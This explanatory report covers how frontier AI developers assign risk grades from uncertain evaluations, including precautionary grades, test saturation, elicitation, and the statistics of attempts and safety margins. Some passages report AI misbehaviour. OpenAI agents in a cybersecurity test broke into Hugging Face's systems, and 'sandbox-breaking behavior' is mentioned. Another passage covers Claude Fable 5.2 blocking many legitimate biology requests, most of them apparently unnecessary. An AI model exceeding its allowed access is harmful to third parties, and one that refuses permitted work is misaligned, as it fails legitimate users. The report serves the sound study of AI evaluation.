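# Publishing AI risk grades when the evaluations are uncertain

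## What is a graded AI risk assessment, and what makes one uncertain?

A graded AI risk assessment is a developer's judgement of how dangerous an AI model is, given as a category such as "High" or "low". Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, make these judgements about a short list of severe harms: help with biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, sabotage by the AI systems themselves, and AI research that becomes too fast for anyone to supervise. They publish most of the grades in system cards, which report a model's safety tests at release. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering several models, some of them unreleased.

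Developers attach actions to these grades, which they rarely do with ordinary benchmark results. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, describes a capability threshold as a level of ability that would pose severe risk and require robust new safeguards. A model that meets the threshold gets the grade, which triggers extra safeguards, restricted access or a halt. The company policies that set these thresholds were voluntary at first. The research centre GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), credits them with laying a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

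### Two kinds of scale

A capability grade describes what a model could help someone do, or do by itself, before accounting for safeguards. A risk grade describes the danger that remains after accounting for safeguards and circumstances. A model can therefore have a high capability grade and a low risk grade, for example if its safeguards are effective.

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, uses the capability grades High and Critical. Its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines High as capability that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical as capability that could open unprecedented new ones. The company applies both grades to biology and chemistry, to cybersecurity, and to AI self-improvement, meaning a model's contribution to building better models. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is Critical in cybersecurity if, given suitable tools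 and access, it can discover new vulnerabilities in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without a human directing each step. An April 2025 commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to a Critical grade. The company was rewriting the framework again in August 2026, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework*.

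Google DeepMind (2025) grades models against Critical Capability Levels, which it reserves for the threats that warrant its most rigorous governance and mitigation. In April 2026 it added lower Tracked Capability Levels. These work partly as alert thresholds, which a model reaches before the critical level and which prompt closer study. But *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside summary, lists both assessment and mitigation as consequences of reaching one.

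Anthropic uses the labels CB-1 and CB-2 for two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, describes both thresholds without the labels. A model meets CB-1, which covers known kinds of weapon, if it gives significant help to people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree. CB-2 covers novel weapons and much better-equipped teams.

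Anthropic also issues risk grades, in phrases such as "very low" and "low". Its policy doesn't list these phrases or assign them probabilities; each grade is the conclusion of an argument. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic used eight numbered claims to grade the risk from misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. One claim was that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and another was that the company's own threat modelling is sufficient. Several of the supporting claims are themselves verbal estimates, such as "somewhat unlikely", so the final grade depends on how the assessors combine many imprecise judgements.

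| Grade | What it triggers | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: High | Security controls; in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, also safeguards against misuse before outside release | System card |
| OpenAI: Critical | Stronger safeguards, starting during development | System card or separate announcement |
| Google DeepMind: Tracked Capability Level | Assessment and mitigation in proportion to the risk | Model card |
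| Google DeepMind: Critical Capability Level | The company's most rigorous governance and mitigation | Model card |
| Anthropic: CB-1 | Filters on requests and answers, vetting of exempt users, hunts for ways around the filters, protection against theft of the model | System card and risk report |
| Anthropic: CB-2 | Protections at least as strong over a wider set of uses; advice to policymakers on early detection | System card and risk report |
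| Anthropic: "very low", "low" | No fixed action; the grade enters the decision whether benefits justify the risk | Risk report and system card |

A high grade from Anthropic once had firmer consequences. According to GovAI, Anthropic's first policy required a fixed set of safeguards at each capability level, and the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put them in place in time. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not commit to following the recommendations on its own. It argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. In his critique *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz identified flexibility as the new policy's basic design principle and argued that the change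 broke promises people had relied on.

### From threat model to published grade

Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, for CB-2. The assessment starts from a threat model, a specific account of how a model could contribute to harm. In this threat model, a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes wants to create a new weapon with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. The team has none of the few hundred specialists in the world who could see such a project through.

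A model meets the threshold if, with its help, the team could do the whole job, from design to dissemination, without the specialist it would otherwise have had to recruit. Anthropic's baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023, presumably so that the bar does not rise as people get used to better tools.

Nobody can run that experiment, so the testers use substitute tasks. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reproduces the relevant passages of the system card. Sixteen participants worked with Mythos 5.2 on a scenario about bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and sixteen on one about rare earths. Expert graders then scored the reports. They estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for submissions made with the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Thirteen participants in the bacteriophage scenario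 and fourteen in the rare earths scenario said the task would have been impossible within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. But no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to overrate the novelty of minor variations. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2.

Evaluation results depend on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance. Testers write better prompts, supply tools, allow repeated attempts and switch off safeguards that would make the model refuse. They aim to match what a determined attacker could get out of the same model.

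The evidence then goes to people who did not run the tests. Anthropic describes this stage most fully for its risk reports. Internal experts draft the assessment, and colleagues look for weak methods and missing evidence. The draft and the criticism then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether deployment can go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. These bodies have to approve the report only when the case for going ahead rests largely on the argument that other companies' models pose risks anyway.

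In OpenAI's sign-off process, a Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides and a board committee oversees, according to the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates AI companies on safety, calls for OpenAI to end the leadership's power to override the group. OpenAI also no longer waits until release to review a model's safety. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one review before a model moves from research to use by employees and another before it goes to outsiders. At Google DeepMind, an internal governance body must approve a safety case, a documented argument that the model is safe enough, before broad deployment, according to ConductAtlas' summary, *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*.

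Publication is the last step, and outside evaluators may have run their own tests by then. Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) that the UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR all tested the model underlying Mythos 5.2 before release.

### Five sources of uncertainty

Even a well-designed test gives an uncertain result if it has too few trials. If a model can complete a dangerous task once in every twenty attempts, testers who run it ten times will see only failures about 60% of the time. Studies with human participants are slower and more expensive than automated tests, so they are smaller. The sixteen participants in the CB-2 exercise also seem to have worked in teams, which would mean they produced fewer than sixteen independent results.

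Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged on its policy updates page (Anthropic, 2026) that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to reason in steps before answering, and best-of-N, which keeps the best of several attempts. It judged the risk of substantial error to be low, which may well have been right, but confirming this would require rerunning the tests with those techniques. Practice also varies across the industry. METR found provisions on elicitation in only seven company policies, compared with twelve for accountability. In the Mythos 5.2 exercise, teams had significant operational problems that better prompts alone would not have fixed. Anthropic attributed these problems partly to its product and tools, so the scores reflect the product as well as the model.

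A grade is also uncertain because the test differs from the harm it stands for. A written plan for a bacteriophage is far from a working weapon. The graders' figure of 15 working days is an estimate of work that nobody did, and a participant who calls a task impossible without the model is giving an impression. The test may overstate the risk if experts rate highly a plan that would fail in the lab, or understate it if the model is most useful for practical steps that a written report leaves out.

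A test can be too easy as well as too hard. It is saturated when models score so high that it no longer separates them. Anthropic's CVE Rediscovery benchmark, a set of 1,829 published software vulnerabilities, is getting close to that point. Help Net Security reported that Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them and Opus 5.5 found 81.3%. An engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, saw Mythos 5.2 roughly double its predecessor's discovery figures in scans of real code. The benchmark could not register another doubling, because Mythos 5.2's score is already within about a tenth of the maximum.

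Saturation is most damaging to rule-out tests, in which a poor result is supposed to show that a model is below a threshold. Once every new model does well, the test can no longer show that any of them is below it. A good result does not prove that a model has reached the threshold either, unless the test was hard enough to serve as a rule-in test as well. Developers then rely on judgement. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that it was increasingly difficult to rule out its threshold for AI research ability with confidence, and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

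Judges can differ even when they have the same evidence. METR reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report with access to extensive non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, and also thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Mowshowitz accepted the CB-2 decision on Mythos 5.2 and, tentatively, the "low" grade for misalignment, but rejected Anthropic's conclusion about automated research. He regards such marginal decisions as "a function of vibes", meaning that the company gathers a lot of data and then somebody makes a call.

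### False alarms, misses and the line

A grade can be wrong in two ways. A miss is a lower grade for a model that meets the threshold, and it puts a dangerous capability into use without the safeguards meant for it. A false alarm is a high grade for a model that does not meet the threshold, and it causes a substantial loss of access for legitimate users. Claude Fable 5.2, the broadly available version of Mythos 5.2, blocks most biology research tasks. Help Net Security reported that it blocked about 55% fewer requests than the previous version in early testing. If its safeguards are equally robust, as Anthropic claimed, many of the earlier blocks were unnecessary.

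Neither error is easy to detect afterwards. When a model with strong safeguards causes no harm, the safeguards may have worked or the model may never have been dangerous. Given the same evidence, a developer can reduce one error only by making the other more likely. Assigning a precautionary grade, a high grade given because the developer cannot rule it out, produces more false alarms but fewer misses.

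A score can be reported with a range, but a grade requires someone to decide whether a model has reached a threshold. Mowshowitz cites a METR estimate that AI speeds up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, potentially as much as 3. Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes a line at double the rate of progress. (The quantities are not quite the same. Anthropic compares the overall pace of capability gains with a historical baseline, so faster research would not count if other factors were slowing progress down by as much.) Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the line, "though this assessment is uncertain", according to the system card quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). Two models on either side of such a line may differ by less than the error in the tests and still be treated differently, because a company either releases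 a model or holds it back.

Some critics want numerical thresholds. The Future of Life Institute asks OpenAI for measurable ones, and Mowshowitz wants to know what score would have triggered CB-2. Outsiders could check whether a model had crossed a numerical threshold, and the threshold would be harder to move after the results came in. Anthropic gave up prespecified tests in 2024, arguing that they can miss emerging risks or trigger too early, and that its most accurate tests change too often to fix in advance. It also stopped requiring a sixfold safety margin in scale between the model under test and the threshold, because the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine how large the margin should be.

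## What have developers published when they could not rule out a high grade?

Anthropic's policy in 2025 had no fixed safety margin, but it put the burden of proof on the lower grade. A model needed stronger safeguards if it had reached a threshold, or if Anthropic had not yet determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" the threshold. Anthropic first applied the second condition to Claude Opus 4. OpenAI made similar decisions about two of its own models over the next nine months, and in August 2026 it announced that it did not know whether an unreleased model was Critical.

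### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under protections called the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Standard, which it had not used for any earlier model. The relevant threshold was a predecessor of CB-1 that also covered radiological and nuclear weapons.

In the most informative test, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group had only basic internet resources, while other groups also had a Claude model without its safeguards. Graders from the consultancy Deloitte gave the control group an average score of 25% and the group with Claude Opus 4 an average of 63%, a ratio of 2.53. In its threat analysis, Anthropic had judged that the risk would stay acceptable at a ratio of 2.8 or below, and that there would be significant additional risk at 5 or above.

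Opus 4's ratio was therefore below the lower mark, but Anthropic judged the result "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3". That was reasonable, because the trial was small and both averages had a margin of 13 percentage points. Moving each average by its full margin, in opposite directions, gives a ratio as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3, a range that includes both marks.

The other tests did not settle the matter:

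- On two long virology tasks, a score below 50% would have ruled the threshold out and a score above 80% would have ruled it in. Opus 4 scored 83% on one and 72% on the other.
- On 33 questions about biological weapons, Opus 4 beat experts on 17. The mark was 27, and the previous model had managed 18.
- On a set of virology troubleshooting questions, Opus 4 scored above the average expert. So had the previous model, and Anthropic considered the test saturated.

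Anthropic also gave weight to the impressions of outside red-teamers, specialists who probe a model for dangerous behaviour. Some found that Opus 4 performed "qualitatively differently" from anything they had tested before.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company "could not rule out the need for the ASL-3 Standard" and was adopting it "as a precautionary measure". Anthropic had not determined that the model required these protections, and it might remove them if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold. Ho and Berg, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, asked exactly how the company had reached its conclusion.

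Anthropic weighed the tests together, without a formula, so an inconclusive result on one test was not enough for a precautionary grade. Claude Sonnet 4, which it assessed at the same time, scored 55% and 64% on the virology tasks, both in the inconclusive range where Anthropic's scheme called for additional evaluation. But Sonnet 4 had raised participants' scores by a factor of only 1.70, and the red-teamers were less worried about it. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4 was below the threshold and released it without ASL-3 protections.

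For Opus 4, Anthropic ran classifiers, which are separate AI models that read prompts and answers as they appear and block a limited class of information. At first they blocked only information about biological weapons. Anthropic paid outsiders to report universal jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that reliably get past a model's safeguards. It also put more than 100 security controls around the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy. One control limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights.

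Four months later, Anthropic had neither confirmed nor withdrawn the grade. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) still called the decision precautionary. It also described a 2024 pilot study in a real laboratory. Eight people carried out basic biology procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Claude gave no measurable advantage, although everyone did surprisingly well. The study was too small to show much, and it used a model older than Opus 4. Anthropic was co-sponsoring a larger study.

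### OpenAI's High grade in biology, July 2025

ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and operate a computer for its user, was the first product OpenAI released with a High grade in biology and chemistry. A model met the threshold for that grade if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI wrote that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could do this, but had "chosen to take a precautionary approach". It switched on the safeguards that go with the grade.

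OpenAI graded ChatGPT agent High, although it performed about as well on the company's dangerous-capability tests as o3, an earlier model that OpenAI had not graded High. The test scores therefore don't explain why the grade changed when it did. OpenAI had been preparing for the change, and in June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold, it outlined stronger safeguards, more testing and tighter security. In August, it gave GPT-5 the same grade in almost the same words.

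The clearest later statement concerns a different kind of model. OpenAI reported that GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a specialist model for the life sciences, "met our threshold for High capability", without calling the grade precautionary. OpenAI had given that model extra training in biology, so the result says little about ChatGPT agent. For its general-purpose models, the company was still using the precautionary wording in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) bases the High grade in biology on four tests:

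| Test | OpenAI's mark for High | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge of the steps to a biological weapon | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts refusals as correct because a model trained to refuse dangerous questions would otherwise look less capable than it is. Scored this way, Astra passed three of the four marks, but it would have failed the hands-on knowledge test without the adjustment. OpenAI thinks this test and the one on unpublished protocols may be saturated, and it is considering retiring both. That leaves the virology questions, which Anthropic had already called saturated in May 2025, though it was using a lower mark.

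These results are consistent with a High grade but cannot show that it is correct. OpenAI accepts this, writing that laboratory studies with human participants "may ultimately change this conclusion".

### OpenAI's High grade in cybersecurity, February 2026

Before OpenAI first graded a model High in cybersecurity, it described GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model, as "very capable" in that area but below High, and said it expected its models to cross the threshold "in the near future". OpenAI also graded the model's successor, GPT-5.2-Codex, below High, although it was significantly stronger.

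OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex next, in February 2026, and called it "the first launch we are treating as High capability" in cybersecurity. The company had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold, but could not "rule out the possibility". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was less careful in a post on X, quoted by Fortune (2026), where he called the model the company's "first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity". Anyone who read only that post could have thought OpenAI had found that the model reached the threshold.

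According to the announcement that Fortune quoted, the safeguards combined safety training, automated monitoring, restricted access to advanced capabilities, and enforcement that used intelligence about attackers. OpenAI called them its most comprehensive cybersecurity safeguards so far.

OpenAI does not appear to have confirmed the grade since. In September 2026, it still referred to "the first model we treated as High capability in cybersecurity". By then it had retired the two tests it had used to assess whether models were High in cybersecurity, a set of hacking puzzles and a benchmark of published vulnerabilities, because models had saturated them. Later models have also made confirming the grade less urgent. OpenAI treated GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, as High too, and reported that the model could find vulnerabilities and produce parts of exploits, which are working methods of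 attack through a vulnerability.

### GPT-6 Astra, August and September 2026

Before releasing Astra, OpenAI disclosed that the model might meet the top grade. It published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) on 7 August. The night before, it had concluded from expert assessments and tests over the previous few days that "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". The statement contained no scores.

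A model meets the Critical threshold if it can exploit zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers, "in many hardened real-world critical systems". Hardened systems have extra defences against attack. A model also meets the threshold if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

Because the safeguards for a Critical grade start during development, OpenAI had to act while it was still unsure of the grade. It isolated its test environments, restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, strengthened protection for the model's weights, and extended monitoring to every use of the model as an agent. It also paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet the new requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would slow until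 the right safeguards were in place.

Part of the delay had another cause. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some training for two weeks afterwards, including some of Astra's. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gave the break-in and the "preliminary evidence" that Astra "may meet" the Critical threshold as separate reasons for caution.

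On 1 September, 25 days after the first statement, OpenAI announced, "We now believe Astra meets the Critical cybersecurity capability threshold". The evidence it published varies in quality. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into exploits, but some of the flaws may have been in its training data. In one task it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different published one that it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a second version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two zero-days in the process.

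Two supervised trials on real software provide stronger evidence. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and some standard tools, but were not allowed to contribute ideas. In the first trial, Astra took 29 hours to break out of a browser's sandbox, the barrier that keeps a web page away from the rest of the computer. The experts then realised that this copy of the browser lacked some of its normal defences, and Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. In the second trial, Astra took up to 12 hours to gain full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

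Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, found more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of the company's 226 challenges in attacking real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its successes included zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest category.

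These results may differ because Irregular meant something stricter by "fully hardened", or because OpenAI got better results by letting the model run for many hours with up to 64 helper agents. The zero-day condition for Critical requires success against "many" hardened systems, but OpenAI's published trials covered two. The evidence shows that Astra can do this kind of work without human direction, but it is less clear how widely that ability extends, so the Critical grade still involves some judgement.

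OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with most of its offensive ability blocked by default. In its ordinary configuration, the model completed 2.4% of tasks that required a demonstration exploit. With Daybreak Blue, an access programme for people who defend computer systems, it completed 92%. OpenAI also added a monitor that reads Astra's reasoning and actions and can stop a task that appears unauthorised. It warned customers that the monitor would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

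### Alert thresholds and undecided zones

Google DeepMind usually reports both whether a model has reached the alert threshold and whether it has reached the Critical Capability Level, where OpenAI and Anthropic give one result. In 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks but not the critical level. The company thought a new version might reach the critical level within months, so it planned more frequent tests and faster work on safeguards. Gemini 3 Pro, released that November, got the same results. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that spends longer reasoning, reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

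With this format, a developer can report that a model is getting close to a high grade without assigning one. If the closer study that follows is also inconclusive, "not reached" can mean either that the model is below the critical level or that nobody has shown it to be above it. The newer Tracked Capability Levels reduce the problem somewhat, because they can trigger mitigation as well as study.

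In July 2025, Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute, sorted a range of frontier models, most of them from other developers, into three risk zones. Models in the green zone are suitable for routine deployment with monitoring, those in the yellow zone need stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, and the red zone calls for a halt. For biology and chemistry, the lab reported that it could not rule out that most of the models were in the yellow zone. It said it would need more detailed threat modelling and deeper assessment to say more.

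| Date | Model | Grade | Wording | Basis | Later confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | ASL-3 protections, precautionary | "could not rule out the need for the ASL-3 Standard" | Trial ratio of 2.53, just under the 2.8 mark; mixed results elsewhere; red-teamers' reports | None by September 2025 |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | High in biology and chemistry, precautionary | "chosen to take a precautionary approach" | Scores similar to those of o3; models approaching the threshold | None; Astra's grade was still precautionary in September 2026 |
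| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | High in cybersecurity, precautionary | "cannot rule out the possibility" | Tests that models have since saturated | None; stronger models followed |
| 7 August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical in cybersecurity, undecided | "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" | Early internal tests and expert assessments | Yes, by OpenAI on 1 September |
| 1 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical in cybersecurity | "We now believe Astra meets" the threshold | Working attacks on a browser and an operating system | Partial; Irregular saw no success on fully hardened targets |
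| 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Alert threshold in cybersecurity | Alert threshold reached, critical level not reached | Google DeepMind's cybersecurity tests | Same pair of results for Gemini 3 Pro |
| July 2025 | Most models tested by Shanghai AI Lab | Yellow zone in biology and chemistry, undecided | Unable to rule out the yellow zone | Shanghai AI Lab's biology and chemistry tests | Left to further assessment |

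### Three policies for an inconclusive result

Developers have handled inconclusive results in three ways. Anthropic gave Opus 4 the stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model needed them, and OpenAI reasoned the same way about ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex. Google DeepMind has in effect assigned its critical levels only to models it has shown to reach them. Shanghai AI Lab reported that it could not decide.

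A single company may use more than one of these policies. In Astra's system card, OpenAI assigned Critical in cybersecurity because it had seen working attacks, and High in biology because it could not rule that grade out. It saw no need to treat Astra as Critical in biology, since the model scored below the thresholds on all four relevant tests. OpenAI had set three of those thresholds partly by surveying 14 outside experts, and it said that setting them was difficult. For AI self-improvement, it decided that Astra was below High. On one of the tests, which used 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own research, Astra scored 78%, below the company's threshold.

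Anthropic's practice has changed. Under the rule it applied to Opus 4, it would probably have given Mythos 5.2 the higher grade, because it was unsure whether the model had reached the threshold for automated research.

A developer's wording alone does not reveal which policy it is following. Anthropic's statement about Opus 4 was formally undecided, as the company had "not determined" whether the model required ASL-3, but it worked as a high grade because the protections were in place from the day of release. OpenAI's statement of 7 August also left the question open and came with immediate restrictions. Shanghai AI Lab's finding triggered no safeguards for most of the models, because other companies controlled those models. For someone judging the danger, the safeguards in force while the grade is in doubt matter more than whether the developer calls it "precautionary" or "undecided".

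How long the doubt lasts depends heavily on the field. In cybersecurity, testers can ask a model to attack a real browser in a laboratory and see whether the attack works. In biology, they must rely on substitutes, such as written plans, quiz questions and slow studies of harmless laboratory work. OpenAI resolved its doubt about Astra's cybersecurity grade in 25 days, but it had been giving its general-purpose models a precautionary grade in biology for almost 14 months.

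## How much testing does it take to show that a threshold is crossed or not crossed?

OpenAI resolved much of its doubt about Astra's cybersecurity grade with two supervised attacks, because a single success proves that a model has an ability. A failure is much weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability, since the same model might succeed on its next attempt or with better tools. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper bound.

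One test measured how well GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, could exploit buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. It exploited only 5% of them. Another team then gave the same model a better scaffold, which is the software that supplies a model with tools and organises its work. With that scaffold, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when it had several attempts. Repeating the original test would only have made testers more confident in an underestimate of the model's ability.

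Barnett and Thiergart argue that testers' failure to get dangerous work out of a model is good evidence that attackers would fail too only if the testers are better at it than any likely attacker. Testers can have advantages, such as access to versions of the model without safety training, but they lose them if someone steals the model's weights. Barnett and Thiergart thought that evaluations in 2024 fell well short of this standard. Any claim that a model is below a threshold for misuse still depends on meeting it.

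### Rule-in and rule-out tests

A rule-out test has to be easier than the threshold, so that any model that meets the threshold would do well on it. Suppose the threshold is the ability to guide a novice through making a virus. A model that cannot answer written questions about virology is unlikely to manage this, so a poor score is evidence that it is below the threshold. A good score does not show that the model meets the threshold, because the novice might still fail in the laboratory.

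A rule-in test, which is meant to show that a model has crossed a threshold, has to be at least as hard as the threshold, so that no model below the threshold would do well. A trial in which novices complete the whole procedure with the model's help, and rarely without it, would qualify. If the novices failed even with the model's help, the model might still be above the threshold, since they might have used it badly or run out of time.

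| | Good result | Poor result |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-out test | Undecided | Evidence that the model is below the threshold |
| Rule-in test | Evidence that the model has reached the threshold | Undecided |

If a model answers the quiz well but cannot help a novice complete the laboratory work, neither test settles whether it has crossed the threshold. Many recent models are in roughly this position in biology.

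In a rule-out test, a poor score can be much stronger evidence than a good one. Suppose, using invented figures, that 95% of models above the threshold would do well on the quiz, and so would 60% of models below it. Someone who starts with even odds should put the chance that a model meets the threshold at 61% after a good score and 11% after a poor one. As models improve, more of those below the threshold will do well. Once 90% of them do, a good score raises the estimate only from 50% to 51%.

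Developers sometimes put both kinds of test on one scale, as Anthropic did with the two marks on its virology tasks for Claude Opus 4. Each mark needs its own justification. The lower one is valid only if no dangerous model would score below 50%, and the upper one only if no harmless model would score above 80%.

### What ten attempts can show

Even if a test represents the threshold well, testers have to repeat it enough times. If a model's true success rate is p and its attempts are independent, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper confidence limit for p is the value that makes this chance 5%.

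| Attempts, all failures | Upper limit on the true success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

Whether a limit of 5% is low enough depends on how often an attacker can try. Someone who makes 20 attempts with a 5% chance each time has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. To be 95% confident that an attacker has at most a 10% chance of succeeding even once, testers need to make about 28 times as many attempts as the attacker can, and every one must fail. If the attacker can try ten times, that means about 285 attempts.

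The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, ten attempts at an attack on a simulated corporate network. The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that it would take human experts 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed it three times, which no earlier model had done.

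Three completions in ten attempts are consistent with any true success rate from about 7% to 65% (a two-sided 95% interval, whereas the limits in the table are one-sided). Even one completion would have proved that the model can carry out such an attack. But for a claim about reliability, the interval is too wide to show whether the model succeeds more than half the time.

AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network. The simulation had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system. OpenAI's Critical threshold concerns hardened systems, so the test did not settle whether the model crosses it.

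AISI then received a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of the same model. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer version completed the attack in six of ten attempts. That result is consistent with a true success rate of about 26% to 88%, which overlaps heavily with the earlier range. Two equally good versions would differ by at least three completions about a quarter of the time. A second simulation, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control equipment, gave stronger evidence of improvement. The newer version completed it in three of ten attempts, and the earlier one never had.

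A failed test may also reveal little about what a model can do. When the earlier version failed on Cooling Tower, it got stuck in the ordinary office network, so AISI learned little about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

Long tasks make this problem worse. Suppose a model gets each of 32 steps right 90% of the time, and a single mistake ends the attempt. It would complete the attack in about 3% of attempts, so ten attempts would usually include no completions. If it got each step right 96% of the time, it would succeed in 27% of attempts. Real steps vary in difficulty and models can recover from mistakes, but a modest improvement can still make a model that seemed unable to finish succeed often. Counting completed steps gives testers earlier warning. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 without ever finishing.

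All these limits assume independent attempts. A model that lacks one necessary skill will fail the same task every time, so ten attempts at each of six tasks provide less evidence than one attempt at each of sixty. If outcomes on the same task have a correlation of 0.5, the sixty attempts at six tasks are equivalent to about eleven independent ones under the standard correction for grouped samples. The upper limit after sixty failures then rises from 5% to about 24%.

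### Safety margins

Developers act at an alert threshold, set below the real one, because a model that is below the real threshold today may cross it before the next test. The gap between the two thresholds is the safety margin. It has to cover how much the model could improve before the next test and then while the developer puts safeguards in place.

AISI's measurements give a sense of the size. It estimates the length of cybersecurity task, in human expert time, that the best models complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. For software tasks, AISI calculated a doubling time of about 4 months from METR's data, with Mythos Preview included. If ability doubles every D months and the margin must last for T months, the threshold has to be 2^(T/D) times the alert threshold:

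| Doubling time | Tests every 3 months | Tests every 6 months | Tests every 6 months, and 3 months to add safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| 4.7 months | 1.6 | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| 4 months | 1.7 | 2.8 | 4.8 |

Suppose a threshold is set at tasks that take an expert 40 hours. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, tests are run every six months, and safeguards take three months to add, the alert threshold should be about 11 hours. If the measurement could also be wrong by a factor of two, it should be about 5 hours. Many models far below the 40-hour threshold would then trigger the alert.

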